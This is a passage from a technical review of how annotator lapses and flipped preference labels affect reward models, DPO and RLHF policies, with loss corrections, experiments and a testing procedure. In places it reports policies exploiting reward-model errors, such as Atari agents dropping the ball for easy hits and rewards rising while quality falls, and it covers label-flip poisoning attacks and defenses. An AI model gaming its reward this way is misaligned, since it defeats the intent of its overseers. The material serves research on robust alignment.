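Despite its name, this formula is equivalent to the mixture loss, not the unbiased loss of robust DPO. Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z) and changes the loss only by a constant, which doesn't affect training. For reward models, it is the same correction that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 with λ = 0.1.

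The new tests are still useful, because Christiano and colleagues never compared their method with and without the lapse rate. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on Anthropic-HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. For each reward model, the starting model wrote 20 answers, the reward model picked one, and GPT-5 compared it with the starting model's usual answer. The table shows how many points the mixture likelihood added to the plain loss's win rate across the four combinations of model and dataset.

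| Method | Human errors only | 40% flips added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 0.2 to 4.2 | 2.9 to 14.3 |
| DPO | 5.4 to 14.1 | 14.8 to 21.1 |

The gains in the first column matter most in practice, but they may not come from correcting wrong labels. On TL;DR, the mixture likelihood raised Llama's DPO win rate from 72.2% to 86.3%. A squared loss that doesn't account for flipped labels reached 86.5%, probably by limiting how far the policy moves to fit each label. Much of the mixture likelihood's gain could have the same cause.

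The mixture likelihood wasn't always the best method either. With 40% of the labels flipped on TL;DR, Llama reached 82.9% with Dr. DPO and 77.2% with the mixture likelihood. Dr. DPO comes from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) and aims to perform well even if the data differ from the true distribution. The paper also covers a problem that label correction can't fix. Adding poor responses to the starting model's data reduced the reward DPO earned from the same preference labels, unless the policy drifted far from that model.

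### Flip rates that depend on the example

A constant flip rate is unrealistic if annotators skim long responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the mixture likelihood with a separate flip rate for each comparison, predicted by

εₓ = σ(ω · h(x) + ω₀)

The features h(x) include the average length of the two responses, the difference in their lengths, how probable each response is under the language model, and how far apart their current scores are. Training starts with a warm-up period for the flip-rate model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

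Suppose the predicted flip rate is 0.02 for a pair of short responses and 0.2 for a pair of long ones, and each pair's label contradicts a reward gap of 4. The gradient is 0.46 for the short pair and 0.05 for the long one, so the contradicting label counts about nine times as much for the short pair, where errors are predicted to be rarer.

Xu and colleagues prove that this loss leads to the same policy as clean data if the flip rates are correct, and that the flip-rate model converges quickly if the policy's predictions are already correct. Neither proof covers the practical case, where both start out wrong. The votes on a single pair aren't enough to separate its gap from its flip rate. Making the flip rate depend on only a few features helps, but those features can also affect quality. For example, if close calls are more common among long answers, the model may count honest disagreement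 as flips.

The formula also allows flip rates above one half, which reverse the gradient. Xu and colleagues see this as a way to correct mislabeled examples automatically. Coin-toss lapses can't push the flip rate above one half, so a developer concerned with inattention can cap the rate there and avoid training on reversed labels by mistake.

### Adaptive margins

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that most unreliable labels are on close pairs. Its loss is −log σ(z − γ), where the margin γ is the gap that training aims for. The margin is larger for pairs the model already separates clearly and smaller for ambiguous ones, and a penalty keeps the margins from differing too much.

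Reducing the margin is poorly suited to handling lapses, which occur at every score gap and do the most damage at large ones. Reducing it from 1 to 0.2 lowers the gradient from 0.73 to 0.55 for a pair with equal scores, but only from 0.993 to 0.985 for a label that contradicts a gap of 4.

The tests don't show whether the method tolerates human errors such as inattention. Four language models each wrote five answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers didn't flip any labels. Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.4% across chatbot benchmarks. With Mistral-7B, the win rate on one benchmark was 22.9%, compared with 20.7% for the same method with a fixed margin. These results suggest that adaptive margins are useful for training in general.

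Their paper also gives the smoothing formula as the loss for robust DPO, so its theorem comparing adaptive margins with robust DPO is actually about smoothing. Its robust DPO results may be too.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

If ε is too high, the mixture and unbiased losses overcorrect, while smoothing shrinks the gaps further. In this table, the true flip rate is 0.05 and labels are unlimited.

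| Assumed ε | Mixture or unbiased, true gap of 1 | Mixture or unbiased, true gap of 4 | Smoothing, true gap of 1 | Smoothing, true gap of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.89 | 2.65 | 0.89 | 2.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 2.98 | 0.85 | 2.40 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.79 | 2.10 |
| 0.10 | 1.15 | No limit | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| 0.20 | 1.71 | No limit | 0.51 | 1.15 |

When nothing limits the gap, the gradient of the mixture likelihood shrinks as the gap grows, so the gap increases more and more slowly, whereas the gradient of the unbiased loss stays almost constant and continues to widen the gap. The mixture likelihood is therefore safer if a developer is unsure about ε.

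Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about the mixture likelihood. They prove that setting ε too high does no harm, and suggest choosing a value large enough to cover any plausible noise. But they assume that attentive people would all choose the same output, which makes an unlimited gap correct. Suppose that in the door example, where 75 of 100 people preferred the longer explanation, everyone read both responses and the true gap is 1.1. With ε = 0.2, the fitted gap is 2.4. With ε = 0.25 or more, the fitted gap grows without limit, as it would if the vote were unanimous.

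Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε by accuracy on held-out labels, which only partly solves the problem. If flips are independent of content, a reward model that agrees with 95% of clean labels will agree with 90.5% of labels that have a 5% flip rate, and the more accurate of two reward models will still tend to agree with more of the noisy labels. But accuracy depends only on which output has the higher score, so it can't show whether the gaps between scores are too large, and gold questions are a better source for ε.

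### Correct labels that look wrong

Losses that ignore surprising labels can prevent a reward model from learning rare exceptions. Suppose detailed medical answers are usually better, and the model has learned to score them 4 points higher. In 1% of comparisons, the detailed answer recommends a dangerous dose, and attentive annotators correctly choose the other one. Such a loss would ignore their labels because they contradict the model's scores.

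| Loss | Gradient if the model is wrong by 4 | Gradient if the model is wrong by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Unbiased, ε = 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Mixture, ε = 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

With the sigmoid loss, a correct label about a dangerous dose has about a fiftieth of the influence it has with the plain loss. The mixture likelihood preserves a quarter of the label's plain-loss influence at a gap of 4, but almost none at a gap of 8. Smoothing and the unbiased loss preserve nearly all of it, but they also preserve the influence of careless clicks.

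Removing comparisons outright has a similar drawback. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who flips up to K labels. Their defense removes the K comparisons whose labels would change training most if flipped, which are those with the most dissimilar outputs. They show that this biases training even if no labels were flipped, unless the removed comparisons have the same average effect as the whole dataset. For the simplified policies they analyze, removing 1% of the data shifts the average gradient by at most 2% of the largest gradient that one comparison can have. But even if the average shift is small, the model learns nothing about a rare topic, such as dangerous doses, when the 1% includes every comparison about it. Yang and colleagues also propose reducing the weight of the K comparisons instead of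 removing them.

A developer can look for such cases by grouping surprising labels by topic. With a 10% lapse rate and a true gap of 4, about 7% of labels should favor the worse output, whatever the topic. If 60 of 100 labels about doses contradict the reward model, lapses can't be the main reason. The model may be wrong about doses, or the annotators may be relying on the same shortcut. An expert can review a sample of these comparisons. If the labels are right, the developer can train on them with the plain loss.

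## Measuring the effect on the reward model and the trained policy

Lapses can do three kinds of damage. Random clicks carry no information, so the developer needs more labels for the same precision. They also shrink the fitted reward gaps, especially the large ones. Clicks that follow a habit, such as always picking the longer response, can make the reward model score the worse output higher. Collecting more labels makes up for the lost information, but it doesn't correct the shrunken gaps or the wrong rankings.

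### What lapses cost in labels

If the gap in reward between two outputs grows from 0 to 0.1, the share of attentive annotators who choose the better one rises from 50% to 52.5%. With a lapse rate of 0.2, only four-fifths of the annotators respond to the change, so the share of all annotators who choose it rises to only 52%. The votes still vary by chance as much as before. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many labels.

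Statisticians define the information that a label gives about the gap as

information = (change in P per unit of Δ)² / [P(1 − P)]

where P is the probability of choosing the better output. At a gap of zero, P is 1/2 and changes by (1 − λ)/4 per unit of Δ, so the information is (1 − λ)²/4. Without lapses it is 1/4. Lapses therefore multiply the information by (1 − λ)².

At a lapse rate of λ = 0.2, 10,000 labels on close pairs are as useful as 6,400 careful ones. About 2,000 of the labels are lapses, and the developer loses the value of another 1,600 because they can't tell which labels are lapses.

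The table shows how many times more labels the developer needs at different gaps, assuming that the fit uses the correct lapse rate.

| True gap | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 26 |

Lapses do much more harm when the gap between two outputs is large, because the only evidence of the gap's size is how rarely attentive annotators choose the worse output. A few random clicks are enough to hide that rate.

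### When the better output stays ahead

Random clicks split evenly between the two outputs, so the better one still gets the majority of votes as long as some annotators are attentive. In their critique of Bradley–Terry reward models, Sun and colleagues similarly prove that if a reward model orders pairs as noisy annotators do, it will, with high probability, also order them as the true reward does.

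The majority argument covers only pairs that annotators compare directly. Suppose output Z has a reward 4 higher than X, and W has a reward 4.5 higher than X. Annotators compare W only with X. They compare Z only with Y, whose reward is halfway between those of X and Z, and they also compare Y with X. If annotators lapse 10% of the time and then choose by coin toss, plain Bradley–Terry with unlimited labels puts W above X by 2.75 and Z above X by 1.68 + 1.68 = 3.36. It therefore ranks Z above W, even though the majority was right on every pair compared. Including the lapse rate in the likelihood corrects this.

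Habits can reverse the majority itself. If annotators always pick the longer response when they lapse, then

P(longer) = λ + (1 − λ)σ(Δ)

where Δ is the reward of the longer response minus that of the shorter one. With λ = 0.2, the longer response wins a majority unless it is worse by more than 0.5. With λ = 0.4, it wins unless it is worse by more than 1.6. A habit of clicking left can reverse majorities in the same way if the software doesn't randomize the sides.

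### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu's experiment tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. Fifty people on Prolific each judged 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of those choices, the next page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they had to explain why it was better. People missed 91% of the switches, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

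This doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were careless. In 35% of cases, the explanation fit the response the person had chosen, so these people had probably read it and remembered something about it. In 21%, the explanation fit the substituted response, and in 36% it was too vague to fit either. The page also showed one response without its letter, which made the switch hard to spot. The experiment shows how poorly people remember their choices, not how often labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation software records the click without switching the responses.

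In the second part of the study, Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by training two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. Wu first swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons, but left the test labels unchanged, including any existing errors. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost and the rate of random clicking that would flip as many labels.

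| Labels swapped | Equivalent lapse rate | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.6 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 1.0 | 17.4 points |

DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped, but the average gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses had already halved with 16% swapped. Gemma's average gap halved at 33%. In theory, swapping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies small gaps by 1 − 2ε, so they halve at 25%, while large gaps halve at a lower percentage. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, but these two models also differ in design.

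A reward model can rank many pairs differently with only a small loss of accuracy. With 10% of labels swapped, the model reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs compared with the model trained on unswapped labels. Most of these reversals cancel out in the accuracy figure, because some make the model agree with the recorded label and others make it disagree. Part of the 11% may be ordinary variation between training runs.

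The scores also followed length more closely, with the correlation between a response's length and its reward rising from 0.16 without swaps to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. At 50%, the rank correlation was 0.39. Labels swapped half the time favor neither long nor short responses, so the preference for length at 50% must come from the model or its training procedure. Random clicking can apparently expose a length bias even if no annotator has one.

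Wu also swapped the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal, and, in a separate test, on only the 30% with the largest gaps, which did much less damage. These results don't show which lapses are worst, because Wu reversed every label in the selected group, whereas guessing can at most even out the votes on a close pair.

Accuracy also declines slowly in other experiments. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and found that reward models kept 79–95% of their accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5. But a model that starts at 65% accuracy and keeps 79% of it is right 51% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes closer to simulating lapses, because it replaces labels with random ones instead of reversing them.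 When a quarter of the labels were random, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4%.

### How win rates fall as noise grows

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how preference noise affects the trained policy. They used DPO to train a language model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to answer users. They treated a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the true reward, using it to generate the correct labels, which they then corrupted, and to measure how often the trained model beat its starting version.

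When less than 30% of labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong and did harm at 50%. The paper's abstract gives only the steepest figure, a 30-point drop for 10 points of noise, which applies only when the labels are already nearly random.

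The information formula explains much of this shape. On close pairs, a label keeps 16% of its information when 30% of labels are flipped, but only 1% when 45% are flipped.

Lapses alone are unlikely to push a dataset into the steep range, since a flip rate of 40% would require annotators to guess on 80% of comparisons. Lapses can add to other errors, but they add less when many labels are already wrong. If a quarter of the labels would be wrong anyway, a lapse rate of 0.2 raises the total to 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%. By Gao and colleagues' figures, this would lower the win rate by less than 5 points.

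The researchers compared three kinds of noise: label flips at a constant rate, errors that are more frequent on close comparisons, and random errors in the rewards that determine the labels. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm. But a win rate counts narrow and large wins equally, so it can miss an increase in rare, terrible answers.

Stronger regularization didn't reduce the damage. Dropping pairs with small reward gaps helped when the noise was concentrated on those pairs, but not when labels were flipped at a constant rate, as happens with random clicking. Gao and colleagues also took the gaps from the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

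### Simulated robots and Atari games

Research on control tasks began measuring these effects earlier, because a simulator provides a true reward to compare with. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues defined several simulated annotators who differ from a perfect one in a single way:

- Stoc follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.
- Mistake reverses 10% of its labels.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of each clip.
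- Skip declines to answer if neither clip shows much of the desired behavior.
- Equal calls close pairs a tie.

They tested two training methods on walking and object-handling tasks. Both did fairly well with Skip and Equal but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On a four-legged robot task, labels from Skip and Equal were more useful than a full set of perfect labels. This is a reason to let annotators skip a comparison or call it a tie instead of making them guess.

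*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method for the Mistake annotator. It scores each label by −log of the probability that the reward model gives it, so more surprising labels score higher. If correct labels never score above ρ, a reversed label scores at least about −log ρ + ρ/2, which is 2.35 when ρ = 0.1. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted as correct in the previous round, then sets its threshold at this bound plus a margin. The margin allows for situations the robot hasn't encountered, and it shrinks during training. RIME trains on labels that score below the threshold, reverses those to which the reward model gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, and leaves out the labels in between.

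With 30% of 1,000 labels reversed, a simulated walker scored 741 with RIME and 431 with PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. Adding label smoothing to PEBBLE gave 425. Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of labels and the error rate. The table compares their results with the number of correct labels that would carry the same information on close pairs. That number is the total number of labels times (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate.

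| Labels | Reversed | Equivalent correct labels | Walker's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20% | 360 | 894 |
| 500 | 10% | 320 | 909 |
| 500 | 20% | 180 | 806 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 160 | 741 |
| 500 | 30% | 80 | 493 |

The scores closely follow the equivalent number of labels, although they vary by 80 to 160 points between runs. Doubling the labels at a 30% error rate recovers much, but not all, of the loss.

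RIME suits this simulation because the Mistake annotator is never unsure and has only one set of preferences, so a very surprising label is almost certainly an error. With human annotators, reversing such labels could turn a correct warning about a rare danger into an endorsement.

Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no background in robotics label 100 comparisons of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward formula written by experts. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

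Some of that 40% may reflect the students' different idea of a good backflip rather than error. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) provides a clearer example, with two sets of human labels for a robotic hand in which 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the programmed reward. Random clicking would contradict it 50% of the time, so at least some of these people were probably judging by a different standard.

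Later methods tolerate more errors. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) compares clips with the whole set of preferred clips instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pairs. Its results stayed stable up to a 20% error rate, while some other methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets.

The best attempt to separate careless labels from labels that reflect different standards is an early paper by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 preference labels. They compared contractors' labels with labels that a program derived from the game score, and then added random mistakes to the program's labels.

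The contractors made mistakes on 5–10% of comparisons. Random mistakes at that rate had little effect in most games, but they did significant damage in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare. The contractors' labels also led to worse play in *Pong* and *Breakout*, mostly because the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. As a result, the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Assuming a lapse rate can't correct for the contractors' preference. The reward model already assumed that 10% of responses were random, as in Christiano and colleagues' work, so the experiments show the harm that remained after this correction.

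### How reward errors reach the policy

Policy training favors outputs with high scores, including outputs whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose 64 answers are equally good, but the reward model's scores vary randomly around their true reward with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score will be about 1.2 points too high.

Wu tested this by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and having each reward model pick the best. The model trained on unswapped labels served as the judge. As the number of candidates grew, every reward model gave its picks higher scores. But when half the labels had been swapped, the judge scored the picks no higher than random ones. The judge was trained on the same dataset and may share its biases, so the test could underestimate the harm.

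Shrunken reward gaps don't affect this kind of selection, because the top answer stays on top, but they matter when training subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the starting model's odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the reward gap between them and τ is the penalty strength. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and a good one otherwise, with a true gap of 4 and τ = 1. Training on the true reward reduces harmful answers to 0.2%. A 10% lapse rate shrinks the fitted gap to 2.65, which leaves harmful answers at 0.8%, nearly four times as many.

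In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied ways to avoid selecting answers that a reward model mistakenly scores highly. They trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped. They combined five reward models by taking either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, these methods improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores without the penalty didn't prevent the true reward from falling as the number of answers grew.

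The researchers chose 25% noise because human annotators often disagree about that much. But if two annotators each make independent errors on 14.6% of clear comparisons, they will disagree on 25% of them. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the noise. Coste and colleagues' methods rely on disagreement between reward models. If careless annotators favor long responses, all five models will learn to favor them too, and the methods won't detect the error.

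Longer training can make the policy worse. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people preferred the policy's answers after 79 steps of ordinary PPO, but by step 158 their quality had fallen sharply, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. In a separate test, 15% label noise lowered the true reward achieved by every training method. Fresh labels during training can correct the reward model's errors. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited a reward model only if it was frozen. When annotators kept labeling the agent's latest behavior, they could mark the exploits as bad.

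### Why held-out accuracy hides the damage

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons they left out of training. If careless annotators labeled those too, their errors make the check less reliable. Random flips usually leave the better of two reward models ahead, but they narrow the gap between the scores. If 10% of the labels are flipped (ε = 0.1), models that are right 95% and 85% of the time will score 86% and 78%.

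If the lapses follow a habit, the worse reward model can score higher on held-out labels. Suppose the shorter response is better by 0.4 in reward, but 20% of labels come from people who always pick the longer one. The longer response gets 52% of the votes, so a reward model that prefers it will agree with 52% of the held-out labels, while one that correctly prefers the shorter response will agree with only 48%.

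Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with the labels, is not a safe substitute because it can fall when the labels get worse. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback reduced calibration error from 0.18 to 0.09, because the reward model had been overconfident without the flips.

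Finally, the policy may produce outputs unlike those in the held-out set. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a case in which a reward learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than one learned from correct labels when tested on the behavior used for reward learning. The reward learned from noisy labels was further from the true reward on the behavior that policy training produced.

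### A test procedure

A developer can measure the damage from annotator lapses with a small set of carefully relabeled comparisons. Before training, the developer sets aside a random sample of, say, 500 comparisons and has several people rejudge each one, with enough time to read and any checking aids that help. These people should be allowed to declare ties. The developer should later add comparisons of the trained policy's answers, because reward errors matter most on those answers.

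Clean labels like these are hard to do without. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine error rates that vary between examples, so they use a few clean labels to estimate them. They work with ratings of single responses, but the same problem arises with pairs. Published estimates of the error rate in Anthropic-HH range from 10–15% in Wu's paper to 39% in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), so a developer can't just look it up.

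The next step is to plot how often the original labels disagree with the reward model against the reward gap it predicts, using only comparisons left out of training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ordered its data in a similar way and found that the fifth with the lowest estimated preference strength made the reward model worse. For lapses, the largest predicted gaps matter most. The table shows the expected share of labels favoring the worse output, with a lapse rate of 10% in the last three columns.

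| Gap | No lapses | Random clicks | Always the longer, and the longer is worse | Always the longer, and the shorter is worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 34% | 24% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 12% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 10% | 0.03% |

A curve that levels off above zero suggests lapses, and plotting longer and shorter responses separately reveals a habit of choosing by length. If 20 of 400 labels at the largest gaps are contrary, the lapse rate is about 10%, assuming lapsed annotators choose at random, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14%. An overconfident reward model or a minority taste can also cause the curve to level off, so the developer should compare the contrary labels with those of careful annotators. If the careful annotators agree with the contrary labels, the reward model is wrong.

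The developer can then add lapses on purpose and retrain. If annotators already lapse 10% of the time, replacing 20% of the training labels with coin tosses lowers attentiveness by 0.18, from 0.90 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Suppose win rate then falls by 3 points. Removing the existing lapses would raise attentiveness by 0.10, so it would probably gain no more than 3 × 0.10/0.18 ≈ 1.7 points, because win rate tends to fall faster as noise grows. A second version should replace labels with clicks on the longer response, and a third should place random clicks consecutively within a few annotators' sessions. Since the developer knows which labels are fake, they can also use these experiments to measure how many a detection method finds.

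The last step is to train a policy from each version and have attentive people compare the answers on new prompts, without knowing which policy produced them. Every training run should use the same starting model and penalty strength, and the judges should see answers from several stages of training in case quality rises and then falls. The comparison shouldn't rely on scores from a reward model trained on the original labels.

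Filtering out careless users and using robust losses have often raised win rates by only a few points, so the comparison has to be large enough to detect differences of that size. With fully attentive judges, a 55% win rate is two standard errors above 50% after 400 comparisons. If the judges lapse 20% of the time, the same policy wins only 54% of comparisons, and the developer needs 625 comparisons to reach two standard errors.
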